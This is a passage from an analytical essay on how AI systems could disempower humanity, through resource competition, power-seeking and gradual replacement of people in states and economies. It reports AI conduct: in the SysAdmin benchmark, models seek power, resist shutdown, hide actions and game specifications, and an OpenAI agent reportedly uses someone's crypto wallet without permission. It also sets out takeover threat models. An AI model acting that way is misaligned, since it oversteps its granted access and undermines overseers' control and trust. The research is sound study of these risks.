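Systems with narrow goals might also cooperate. Bales imagines a group of them signing a binding contract to seize control of civilisation and use it for all their goals. If seizing control were easy enough, this might be the simplest way for each system to get the little it wanted. The group would then behave much like one system with a broad goal. Bales notes that this relies on strong assumptions about what the systems could do and how well they could coordinate.

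### Losing a say in civilisation

Bales describes three ways in which AI systems' power to act could disenfranchise humanity. The systems could use this power to control people and therefore their decisions. They could take so many resources that people had too few left to build a civilisation they would want. Or they could leave people enough for a flourishing society and control nearly everything else.

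The case in which people keep most of Earth while AI systems settle the rest of the Milky Way belongs to the last kind. Bales gives two reasons why the systems might leave Earth to people. They might have very broad goals but also care a little about people. Or people might have weapons that could survive an attack and do terrible damage in return, so that Earth's resources were not worth the risk. Life would feel similar in either case, but if only the systems' concern protected people, people would depend on the systems' goodwill, which Pettit would call domination. Weapons would give people some protection that did not depend on what the systems wanted.

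Whether people have lost anything in this case depends on the baseline. They do not control the galaxy now, so they would have no less than before. But Bales introduces disenfranchisement as the loss of the influence humanity would otherwise have had. By that standard, people have lost very little if they would never have left the solar system, but if they would have settled the galaxy themselves, they have lost their say over almost everything they might have built.

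Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, suggest a reason to worry less. They are mainly concerned with control over resources that matter to humanity's fate. One of Jupiter's moons might be crucial for some goals, but controlling it would not give a system as much power over people as controlling all the iron on Earth. Control of a whole galaxy is harder to dismiss, because people might want to settle parts of it, and a civilisation with that much matter and energy could probably overwhelm Earth later if its goals changed.

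According to Bales, how bad this outcome would be, and so whether to call it disempowerment, depends partly on what the AI systems build and on whether morality is insatiable, meaning that more resources always allow more good to be done. If one planet is enough for everything worth doing, losing the others matters little. If every star could support billions more good lives, it would be a tragedy for AI systems to use them all for something worthless, but perhaps not if the systems created something valuable of their own.

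Bales considers a society in which people and AI systems live together and the systems have most of the control. If the systems had moral status, meaning that their interests mattered for their own sake, and greatly outnumbered people, it might be fair for them to have more influence. Similarly, if an island of 1,000 people invited 9,000 settlers and made them citizens, the islanders could not fairly complain about being outvoted, but they could reasonably have decided not to invite so many. In the same way, Bales argues, people could have good reason not to create the AI systems, even if it would be just for the systems to have most of the influence once they existed.

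### Whether systems would want that much

The argument so far assumes that some AI systems would keep acquiring resources at people's expense. This assumption is usually supported by the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom's 2012 version holds that some things, such as resources, help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

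Thorstad objects that agents do not pursue everything that would help them. Even if they do pursue resources, the argument for disempowerment needs a much stronger claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. This is the claim that many agents will pursue resources, or other kinds of power, to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. For example, most people want a salary, but hardly any want to rule the world, even if they thought they could.

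Tarsney proves a version of the weaker claim, that agents tend to pursue power. The proof concerns an agent that chooses whatever serves its goals best on average, when we know nothing about what those goals are. If one situation offers every option that another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. The extra options may be useless to the agent, in which case it has no reason to prefer either situation, but they never make a situation worse for it.

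Resources sometimes improve a system's chances of getting the outcome it prefers, as well as adding options. Suppose a system can give whichever of three outcomes it likes best a 60% chance of happening, with 20% for each of the others, and more computing power would raise the 60% to 80%. Tarsney's result then implies that the system will want the computing power whichever outcome it prefers, as long as it isn't indifferent between all three. But Tarsney admits that this is an idealisation, because real resources rarely help with every goal, and almost every choice closes off some options while opening others.

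Such a system would also accept some risk to get the computing power. Suppose its favourite outcome is worth 1 to it and the others nothing, and that an attempt to get the computing power fails with probability p and leaves the system with nothing. The attempt is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × 0.8 > 0.6

which means that p must be below 25%. If the prize were absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, the system would accept a risk of up to 40%. But if it already had a 95% chance of getting what it wanted, even absolute power would be worth a risk of only 5%.

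Tarsney therefore concludes that instrumental convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. It may not be very informative about agents in a world like today's, where nobody can hope for anything close to that, and where seeking power is dangerous and means giving up other things, such as a quiet private life. Carlsmith similarly argues, in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, that an AI system faces much more complicated trade-offs if it cannot take over the world very easily.

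Levinstein and Rushing distinguish controlling resources from being well placed to reach a goal despite surprises. If two people are taking a bus to the airport and it breaks down, the one with money for a taxi can still catch the flight. Any capable agent with a distant goal has reason to prepare for surprises, but the best preparation depends on the goal. Money is of little use to someone who wants to become a Catholic monk. A mathematician might cross the street for $10 million but refuse to spend half her life getting rich, because she would rather prove theorems.

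Levinstein and Rushing expect advanced AI systems to prepare for surprises, but think it unclear whether this would lead the systems to seize resources. A system could do so if it saw people as a threat to its survival, or needed large amounts of a raw material that people also need. Their personal estimate of the probability that an advanced system would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence is 25%, which is much too high to ignore.

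### What training might produce

Much depends on which goals training produces, since nobody picks an AI system's goals at random. *Loss of control*, by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, starts its case for concern with the claim that people will probably build advanced AI systems with long-term goals. Companies do have reasons to build systems that can pursue a project for years. But a long-term goal doesn't necessarily require unlimited resources, since a system that has to run one ferry for thirty years needs only the ferry and some fuel.

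The worry is that training could produce a broader goal than anyone intended. In one experiment that Thorstad discusses, an agent trained where trees were plentiful learned to cut them down as fast as possible. Nothing in its training had taught it to leave any standing, and it caused deforestation when the experimenters moved it to new surroundings.

Thorstad accepts that such failures happen but doubts they will grow into catastrophic ones. A system that cared slightly too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or care so much about something else that it would disempower them anyway. Thorstad thinks language models are unlikely to make such crude mistakes, because they have learned from text about nearly everything people know, including morality. Thorstad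 told OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

This is weak evidence about what a system would do, because a model can answer an ethical question correctly and still act differently during a long task in which nobody raises it. The evidence does show that a badly worded instruction need not become a system's only goal, although some older examples were based on the assumption that it would.

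Thorstad also rejects the idea that harmful goals are likely because there are so many of them. Turner and colleagues' theorems count how often an agent would prefer to keep its options open if we rearranged the values it gives to outcomes. Thorstad would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the two values would reverse that preference, and adding blackmail and murder to the options would create many more arrangements that favour a crime. But these arrangements don't make Thorstad any more likely to commit one, because upbringing doesn't assign values at random. Similarly, the number of goals that would lead a system to take everything is little evidence of how often training produces such goals.

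The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose work Thorstad discusses, adds that disempowering people might reduce a system's options by leaving it with fewer agents to deal with. For instance, a system that wanted trading partners would be worse off if it ruined them.

*Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* (2025) raises a different objection. It argues that the usual predictions assume that artificial general intelligences (AGIs) will have world models, or internal representations of how the world works, similar to ours. Money and land are obviously useful to someone with a human world model, but a system that represented the world very differently might not seek them, or any other kind of power we would recognise. It might also seek kinds of power that nobody has thought of, so the danger would be harder to predict but not clearly smaller.

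The objection also seems weaker for systems that learn from human writing and work in human businesses, since they have many chances to learn what money does. Whatever a system's world model, its computers need electricity and physical space.

Some writers think the danger doesn't depend on instrumental convergence. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that training can give models a tendency to seek power even when it doesn't serve their goals. A model might be excellent at hacking but poor at judging whether a hack would help with a larger plan. It could then do serious damage pursuing a plan that had no chance of working. If Taylor is right, Thorstad's and Tarsney's doubts about what a rational agent would do are less reassuring. But a failed attempt to seize power would usually be a disaster people could recover from, unlike a permanent loss of resources.

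Even AI systems that seek power may not ruin people. The essay *what would power seeking misaligned agi actually do* argues that groups and species with conflicting goals have often settled into arrangements that were catastrophic for neither, and that there is no reason to expect anything different between people and AGI. One reason to expect a different outcome is that such arrangements tend to last when each side can hurt or help the other. Farmers can drain a marsh without bargaining with the frogs that live there because the frogs can do little to hurt or help them, and people might be in the same position with a much more capable system.

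In *Defining dangerous AI*, an AI system is dangerous if it can greatly influence others across many environments and its relationship to them could reward it for harming them. Agents may compete, depend on each other or have complementary abilities. A system that depended on people to mine its copper would have a reason to keep them fed, while one that competed with them for farmland would not.

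### What current models do

Researchers have begun to test whether leading models take more than they need. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven models in charge of a Linux computer in a sealed test environment and gave them 2,800 tasks in all, such as creating a user account with limited access. An ordinary solution was always enough, but the models could gain something by going further, such as permanent control of the machine. In some runs, the researchers warned the model that they would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests.

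Each model's rate of power-seeking was between 0 and about 5%, after the researchers corrected for errors by the AI judges. Power-seeking included hoarding resources and four other kinds of behaviour, including resisting shutdown and hiding what the model had done. When the researchers explicitly prompted models to seek power, the judges detected it every time, so the low rates were probably not due to the judges missing it. The models more often gamed the specification, meaning they did what a task literally said but not what its author wanted.

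These results are evidence against the idea that today's models grab resources whenever they can. They are weaker evidence about broadly scoped goals, because each task lasted at most 25 turns. The benchmark also counted only what a model took beyond the needs of its task, so seventeen systems that each took exactly the 5 units they needed would have a perfect score.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tested 13 models for several unintended motives, including seeking power as a means to an assigned goal. In Alibaba's Qwen models, these motives were stronger when step-by-step reasoning was switched on. This is some evidence against Thorstad's expectation that more capable systems will make fewer mistakes about what to value. But the finding combines power-seeking with other motives, such as an excessive desire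 for approval, so it does not show that reasoning makes models seek more resources.

Outside these tests, an internal OpenAI research model used someone's funded wallet without permission in June 2026, according to *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and needed tokens to pay the fees on a test network, but couldn't get free ones. The tokens had little real value, and the model had a narrow goal. Still, it stole them when that was easier than getting them properly, as in Bales's argument. A narrow goal may limit how much a system takes without stopping it from taking what belongs to others.

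### Ten claims and a sceptical verdict

Bales's ten claims cover AI takeover in general, and competition for resources does not depend on all of them.

| Claim | Does competition for resources depend on it? |
|---|---|
| Some AI systems will be driven by goals | Yes |
| Some of these goals will be broadly scoped | Yes, unless many modest systems add up |
| People will lack the control needed to make the goals compatible with human flourishing | Yes |
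| The goals will give systems a reason to seek power | Yes, at least in the form of resources |
| Some systems will be much more capable than people at relevant tasks | Largely, since people could otherwise defend what they need |
| Goal-driven systems will outnumber people | Only if each system takes little |
| People will voluntarily hand such systems substantial power | No, but it would make acquisition easier |
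| A Goldilocks zone exists | No |
| Force will serve systems better than peaceful cooperation in using people's labour and removing threats from them | No |
| Systems will seek power to act in contexts where this disempowers others | Yes |

Radical disempowerment might not follow even if all ten claims were true. But Bales considers the case for disempowerment relatively strong if the strongest of them hold, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky tend to assume.

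Bales guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably, partly because the argument that they will is doubtful and partly because people will probably act to reduce the risk. Bales also thinks we should be sceptical of extreme views about AI progress and of apocalyptic predictions unless there is strong evidence for them, but doesn't defend this attitude in the paper and concludes only that the question is open.

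Scepticism about AI progress has become much harder to defend since Bales wrote this in 2024, because leading models can now finish tasks that take a person a week. Doubts that AI systems will have insatiable goals have held up better, and the low rates in *SysAdmin* give them some support. But even without insatiable goals, a large number of systems that each take only what they need could together use up resources that humans depend on.

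## Replacing people in the institutions that depend on them

People can also lose influence to AI systems that take nothing from them and only do the jobs employers give them. Suppose a country's tax office, army and newspapers replace their staff with AI systems, which work faster for less money and do exactly what their employers want. The employers then no longer have to stay on tolerable terms with the people they used to need to collect taxes, fight wars and write the news.

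This is the core of the argument for gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit and colleagues published in January 2025 and presented that year at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Parts of it are older. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Paul Christiano warned that AI systems might become very good at meeting easily measured targets, such as fewer reported crimes, without achieving what people want, such as fewer crimes. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Andrew Critch imagined automated companies that trade with one another until they use up resources people need to live, without anyone intending it. The idea reached a wider audience in October 2026 with CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

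### Votes, purchases and being needed

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims. The first is that states, economies and cultures respond to what people do and, on the whole, give people what they want, though nothing guarantees this. History has many counterexamples, such as states that seized property, revoked rights or committed genocide. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge these cases but reply that even these states relied on people, which left people with some influence, and that the systems eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs. This is only modest comfort, because such a collapse can take a long time.

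Their second claim is that people keep these systems on course both explicitly, through actions such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought. Passengers can explicitly influence a city's bus company by complaining to the council or taking the train instead. Drivers influence it implicitly, even if they never complain, because the company has to offer shifts they will accept. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

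Being needed doesn't ensure good treatment. Slave-owners needed their slaves' labour and got it by force. People can also be treated well without being needed. Many countries spend heavily on pensioners and on people too ill to work. One could reply that pensioners can vote and have working relatives who would object if the government let them starve. It is therefore hard to tell how much of their protection comes from anyone's usefulness and how much from law, affection and moral belief.

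### When an institution no longer needs people

The third claim is that both kinds of steering weaken as these systems come to rely less on people. This is true of the implicit kind almost by definition. It is less obvious for the explicit kind, because the legal right to vote doesn't depend on having a job. But the state's reliance on people helps enforce that right. A president who ignores an election result today risks strikes, unpaid taxes and disobedient soldiers. If AI systems did the work, funded the state and ran the army, the president would risk much less.

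Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a bargaining model to work out when being needed is enough to protect people. Humanity and the AI population divide a fixed stock of resources. AI makes the resources more productive, so people can be as well off as they were before AI with only part of the stock. If each unit becomes four times as productive in human hands, for example, a quarter is enough. Call this share x. The AI's independence, θ (theta), is what it could produce without any human help, as a fraction of what the same resources would yield with it. If the AI does not care about people, a deal can leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if

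θ < 1 − x

provided that x is also enough to keep up the work people do for the AI. Suppose x is a quarter and the AI could produce 100 units with all the resources and human help. If it leaves people their quarter, it produces 75. An AI that could produce only 50 units by itself gains from this deal. One that could produce 90 by itself does better without people.

The formula does not include the AI's capability. An AI that became ten times as productive but still needed people just as much would have as much reason to deal with them as before. The outcome depends on whether that need ends. Mohseni assumes it will end as AI improves, but accepts that it might not if new tasks for people keep appearing.

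People who are no longer needed may still have leverage if they can do damage. If x is a quarter and the AI is fully independent, they would have to be able to destroy more than a quarter of what it could produce. This gets harder as the AI's output grows, because the same amount of damage is a smaller fraction of it.

Mohseni also points out that a peaceful agreement can leave people worse off than before. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed. A tenant whose new landlord can evict her may willingly sign a lease that makes her poorer than she was before he bought the building, because homelessness would be worse.

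In the model, AI systems are a party with preferences, but Mohseni notes that if AI remains a tool, the other party is whoever controls it. The same reasoning then applies to a government with an automated staff and the population it no longer needs.

### Taxes, soldiers and law

States need people to pay taxes, obey orders as soldiers and police, and run the legal system. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's work and 20% from companies that run AI systems. A general strike would cost it up to 80% of its revenue. If the shares were reversed, the same strike would cost it at most 20%.

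Soldiers and police officers can limit a government's power by refusing its orders. In August 1991 a coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. An automated force would refuse such orders only if its designers had built it to do so, and a government that expected to use the force against its own citizens would have reason to leave that ability out.

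*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues, to the contrary, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Outsiders can hack the systems or use similar ones against the state. AI agents cannot feel loyalty or honour, which strong states have relied on, and the threat of punishment does not motivate them. The state will also face more citizens who resent losing their jobs. But a system that has no loyalty also can't shift its loyalty to protesters, so the state might exchange the risk of mutiny for the risk of hacking, and nobody knows which is greater.

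AI systems could come to shape the law while politicians stay in office. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Tom Davidson, who discusses this passage in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), thinks this would be good if the systems were aligned, meaning that they tried to do what people wanted. He argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded or incompetent, and that failing to hand decisions to something better could be a grave mistake.

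The effect of replacing government staff with AI systems depends on whose wishes the systems follow. If they served the president personally, they could help turn a republic into a dictatorship. If they served "the state", whose aims nobody has fully written down, officials might approve one sensible-looking proposal after another with little influence over the result. Davidson suggests giving everyone an AI system that represents their political interests, which would help, but only if the government still had to listen to those systems.

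### What oil states show

Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear to a state that lives on oil, because its government already has less need of its citizens' work. According to Smith and Waldner's *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, the economist Hossein Mahdavy observed in 1970 that such "rentier states", which receive large payments from abroad for something like oil, can fund themselves without taxing their citizens. That makes their governments more independent of the citizens and leaves them money to buy off some opponents and coerce others. Later writers summed this up as "no representation without taxation", reversing the American revolutionaries' slogan.

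The evidence that oil helps dictators is fairly strong. In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2015) reviews hundreds of studies and concludes that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. No country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. A meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil had a negative effect on democracy.

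Bad government could conceivably lead countries to pump more oil, which would produce the same pattern even if oil did no political harm. Ross replies that bad government tends to reduce oil production, because companies are reluctant to explore in badly governed countries. Rich democracies attract about ten times as much foreign investment in mining per square kilometre as developing countries do. If oil had no political effect, we should therefore find less of it under dictators.

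In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) challenged the consensus by following individual countries over long periods, using data going back to 1800. They had written in an earlier draft that dependence on oil and minerals was not associated with the undermining of democracy or with less complete transitions to it. Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed their data in *The Big Oil Change* and found that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that there has been a pronounced resource curse since about 1980. Andersen and Ross attribute this change to governments in developing countries capturing profits during the 1970s that had mostly gone to foreign companies.

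If this is right, the effect of AI depends heavily on who collects the profits. A government that taxed a large AI industry at home could come to depend less on its citizens' work. A government whose citizens lost their jobs to AI systems owned abroad might just have less money, and would still need whatever taxes its citizens could pay.

Smith and Waldner doubt that the resource curse is general even today, arguing that it is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They think the small Gulf principalities distort the statistics through survivorship bias, the error of looking only at cases that lasted, and find no evidence of a curse once they correct for this. Indonesia and Mexico became democracies although they were major oil producers, and oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. The United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources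 and stayed democratic.

The studies in Ross's review disagree about how oil affects existing democracies. Some find that it makes them more stable, some find no such effect, and a few find that it strengthens rich democracies with strong institutions but endangers others. The comparison with oil states therefore gives some support to the fear that people living under a dictator will find it harder to win power once the state no longer needs their taxes. It gives much less support to the prediction that established democracies will decay for the same reason.

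Oil is also a limited test, because oil revenue can replace taxes but not the people who police streets, run ministries and write newspapers. Even the richest oil state has needed people for most of what it does, so its experience may understate what would happen if AI did all of this work. On the other hand, citizens of several Gulf monarchies have high incomes and good public services although they cannot vote their rulers out. Losing political power in this way need not make people poor, but their comfort then depends on their rulers' goodwill.

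### Culture without people to carry it

Kulveit and colleagues' fourth claim is that where social systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. A company that earns money when people can't stop scrolling already has a reason to make its videos compulsive. If AI systems produce and test a million versions a day, the company will get much better at this, even if every system does exactly what the company wants.

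The same abilities could help people get what is good for them. Davidson argues that people who fall for exploitative content will visibly do badly and lose status, while others will imitate those who choose content that helps them flourish. This may work for harms that are quick and obvious, but less well if the harm takes decades to appear, or if nearly everyone suffers it, leaving few flourishing people to imitate.

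Harmful ideas have also had a limit on their spread, because an idea that ruins the people who hold it tends to spread slowly or die out with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect whose members give up sex, have almost disappeared. Davidson, who is sceptical of much of the argument, agrees that this limit would no longer apply once human labour was unnecessary. If AI systems could write, preach and recruit for a movement, it could survive even if it ruined its followers.

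But people would still choose what to watch and read. Davidson argues that they will keep control of culture if they keep most of the money, because producers will have to give them what they want. One weakness is that people's wants come partly from the culture around them. For example, children in a town with one newspaper grow up with opinions the newspaper helped to form, so their later choice to subscribe does little to check its editor.

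People have limited attention, so a group that produces more media than its opponents may not gain much influence from it. Suppose groups that favour giving AI more power fund 99% of the systems that make films and articles, and groups that oppose it fund 1%. If that 1% could still produce more good material than anyone has time to watch or read, the extra volume from the other 99% would make little difference. The groups that favour giving AI more power would have a greater advantage if they also owned the platforms where people find this material, because they could then choose what people see first.

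### How one remedy can create another problem

The fifth claim is that the economy, culture and the state depend on one another, so trouble in one worsens the others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that money on lobbying and advertising, which makes replacement easier and brings in more profit. Attempts to protect people in one area can therefore put more strain on another.

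*Position* (2026) accepts the comparison with oil states and argues that governments should start taxing AI use before they lose all incentive to look after their citizens. Such a tax could fund people's incomes after their wages disappeared. But it would also give the government revenue that did not depend on citizens' work, which is what worries theorists of the rentier state. Citizens would then need some other power over the government, such as free elections and an independent press. The press would be a weak protection if AI companies had bought it.

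One could object that connections between institutions can also keep them healthy. A free press exposes corrupt officials, honest courts protect the press, and voters who can afford lawyers use the courts. Since these institutions start in fairly good condition in many countries, it isn't clear why they should weaken each other rather than support each other. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that AI pushes all of them to replace people at the same time, because machines are becoming the cheaper alternative in each.

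Even then, mutual reinforcement does not have to end in collapse. Suppose people lose 10% of their influence when AI takes over their jobs, and each percentage point lost leads to the loss of another half point through lobbying and weaker laws. The losses are then 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, adding up to 20%. If each point lost instead leads to a further loss of 1.2 points, the losses are 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, and no influence is left after seven rounds. Kulveit and colleagues show how the losses could feed on one another, but not that each loss would cause a larger one. Without an estimate of how strong these effects are, we can't tell whether the decline would be serious but limited, or total.

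### Competition between armies

Competition puts institutions that keep people in charge at a disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues predict that decision-makers at all levels will face pressure to reduce human involvement, and that those who resist will eventually be replaced by those who don't. The pressure is probably strongest in war, where a slow decision can be fatal and no higher authority can make both sides wait.

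Suppose two rival countries separately decide each year whether an officer must approve every strike their AI systems propose. If both require approval, each scores 3. If only one drops the requirement, it gains a military advantage and scores 4, while the other scores 1. If both drop it, they score 2 each, because neither has an advantage and the risk of accidental war has increased. In any single year, a country does better by dropping the requirement whatever its rival does, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3.

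The outcome can be better if the countries face the same choice year after year. Davidson thinks this is likely, and that coordination should be fairly easy because only a few leaders have to agree. Suppose each country will keep the requirement until it catches the other cheating, then drop it for good. A cheat scores 4 a year until discovery and 2 a year afterwards. If each year matters d times as much as the one before and cheating takes k years to discover, it is better to keep the agreement as long as

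dᵏ ≥ 1/2

If d is 0.9, the agreement holds if each side would discover cheating within six years. But a country could stop requiring human approval through a software update, which satellites could not see, so discovering the cheating might take longer. The reasoning also fails if a short period of cheating could win a war, because the losing side could not punish it later.

The United States and China have begun to coordinate. Axios reported in September 2026 that they had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and that China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". According to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary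 Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this.

These statements are evidence that both governments see a shared interest in keeping people involved. They do not yet solve the problem in the example, because they give neither side a way to check what the other is doing. An officer who has two seconds to approve each of a thousand targets could also count as "involved".

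A country that automates its army to keep up with a foreign rival could also weaken a check on its own government, because it would be replacing soldiers who could have refused to fire on a crowd. This could happen even if automation was a sensible response to the rival and nobody meant to remove the check.

### Whether people would resist

Kulveit and colleagues claim, in the last of their six claims, that if these systems all stop serving people, humanity will be unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and people might not even be able to feed themselves. They expect this loss to be global and permanent. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

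Davidson replies that slow changes leave time to respond. People would understand the problem much better once it had begun, they could use AI to help solve it, and everybody would have a reason to act if everybody was losing power. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that people's means of acting weaken along the way. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to get rules on the use of AI, and succeeded because the studios needed scripts. If studios no longer needed writers, a strike would achieve nothing. So a slow decline would give people plenty of warning, but they would have reason to act on it early.

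Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual scenarios leave out most of what sociologists know about technological change. The scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, and society meets disaster with almost no opposition. Yet English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers did the same to threshing machines in the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than those earlier workers were. Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and radicals who have lost their work or independence to it.

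The division could also extend to private life. Some people will grow attached to AI companions and carers, and may defend them politically. Others will feel that the systems restrict their freedom and rebel against them, as the psychological theory of reactance predicts. Jedlička therefore expects countries to have different futures, depending on which group is stronger in each.

The machine-breakers are a mixed precedent because they did not stop the machines. Jedlička acknowledges that their direct impact was often brief, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the order it attacks. So the history shows that people are likely to resist, but not that resistance is likely to succeed. In the example where each loss of influence causes further losses, resistance would help by making each round of losses smaller. If each point lost caused a further loss of half a point instead of 1.2 points,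 people would keep 80% of their influence instead of losing it all.

A stronger objection to the word "global" is that countries differ. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and has a tradition of protecting workers, while the Chinese Communist Party closely controls the country's economy and public debate. Jedlička therefore thinks AI will spread at different speeds and have different effects. For disempowerment to reach every country, cautious countries would have to lose so much to their competitors that they gave up their protections. That is plausible for armies, which have to be able to defeat rivals, but less so for schools or hospitals.

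Jedlička also suggests that fear of advanced AI could change history before the technology arrives. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will and rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, if enough people expect AI to transform or endanger society, their reaction might redirect its development, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity". A prediction of disempowerment could then fail because so many people believed it. But Jedlička offers no way to estimate how likely this is, and accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for years before any revolt.

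### Everyone, or nearly everyone

Even if most people lost their influence, the leaders of governments and AI companies might keep theirs. Davidson finds it hard to see how they could lose it if their AI systems were aligned. These leaders, perhaps a few dozen people, could ask a truthful system whether their current course would ruin them. Davidson guesses that a future in which aligned AI leaves every human disempowered is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power in human hands or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

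However, leaders' formal power may not last. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he has no say in how the government spends them. An institution could similarly keep acting in its leaders' names after they had stopped deciding anything. But English kings did not lose power through delegation alone. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I, and a later rebellion drove out James II. If leaders have usually lost power to rivals who fought them for it, history offers a closer precedent for an AI takeover than for a gradual loss of power.

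Davidson also tries to construct the most convincing story in which everyone loses. About twenty leading AI companies compete, and hundreds more adapt their models for customers. The systems don't seek power, but they flatter their users and play down distant dangers because systems that do this sell better. Users come to believe it is fine for AI systems to spend resources on projects of their own, even worthless ones, because this belief excuses what they already do. The few people who want honest systems build fewer companies and slowly lose ground.

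Mohseni's model contains a similar problem. If AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, systems that care about people will last only while someone reliably punishes the variants that don't care, for instance by retiring them or refusing to buy them. In Davidson's story, customers reward those variants instead. Davidson found this story more convincing than expected, but it depends on systems staying moderately misaligned for a long time. Davidson doubts that they would, because millions of AI systems working on the misalignment would probably either fix it or turn out to be sabotaging the work.

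The argument that power could gradually become concentrated among fewer people is stronger, since it doesn't require anyone's AI to disobey. Roger Myerson, a Nobel laureate in economics, raises a similar worry based on the history of work in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He divides workers into "networkers", who could do their jobs from home during the covid-19 pandemic, and "caretakers", who had to be physically present to look after something or someone. Networkers receive information over the internet, apply their knowledge to it and send out more information. AI systems could in principle learn to do any such job, given enough examples of how experts do it.

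Motors replaced human muscles, but the telegraph and its successors made human brains more useful by bringing them information from far away. Over the twentieth century, a much larger share of humanity came to work in the offices where large organisations make decisions. Myerson thinks the growth of this educated middle class may have helped democracy spread. AI could reverse the trend by making administration cheap, which would allow fewer people to run larger organisations.

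Suppose a ministry employs 10,000 officials. Any of them can leak a document, delay an illegal order or resign in protest, so a minister who wants to abuse the office has to win over many of them. If 50 people and a set of AI systems can do the same work, the minister has far fewer people to persuade. This can happen without a coup or a misaligned system, although the risk would be lower if the law required the AI systems to refuse illegal orders and report them to a court.

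Myerson warns that such a concentration of power could undermine vital political institutions unless people reinforce their local foundations. The division between networkers and caretakers suggests one reason why local institutions might stay stronger than national ones. A town would still need its nurses, electricians and firefighters after national ministries had replaced their analysts, so those workers would keep some leverage until robots could do the same work.

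## Wages, ownership and people's weight in the economy

Nurses and electricians who were still needed would keep their wages and leverage. Wages also give people influence over what an economy produces, because businesses respond to what people buy. If a town's residents switch from coffee to tea, cafés, importers and eventually farmers adjust without anyone ordering them to. If people's income shrank and somebody or something else did most of the spending, businesses would adjust to those buyers instead.

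### How people steer an economy

Kulveit and colleagues describe the modern economy as mainly people producing goods and services for other people. Consumer spending is around 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and households can spend that much mostly because they earn wages.

Much of the other 30% serves people too. A company invests in a bakery only because it expects people to buy bread. AI could end investment's dependence on consumers. Data centre operators might buy chips to design better chips for more data centres, without producing anything for households. This would count as GDP growth even if it benefited no one.

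Consumption's share of GDP measures households' weight in spending, but it is a poor measure of how well they live. According to FRED's *Shares of gross domestic product*, consumption was 74% of US GDP in 1929, the first year of the series. It rose to nearly 82% in 1932, during the Depression, and fell below 54% in 1942, when the government was buying weapons. Households' share of spending fell during the war as the government's rose, but the government still needed them as workers and soldiers.

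People's influence as workers could shrink too. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if people refused to work in a harmful industry, such as tobacco, it could easily use competent AI workers instead.

### When wages rise before they collapse

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what happens to wages as AI gets closer to doing everything people can do. It divides work into very small tasks. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory, preparing slides and noticing that a student looks confused. In the model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and this level rises as computing power grows. Production needs all the tasks, and more of one only partly makes up for less of another.

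A worker earns more than a machine as long as

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

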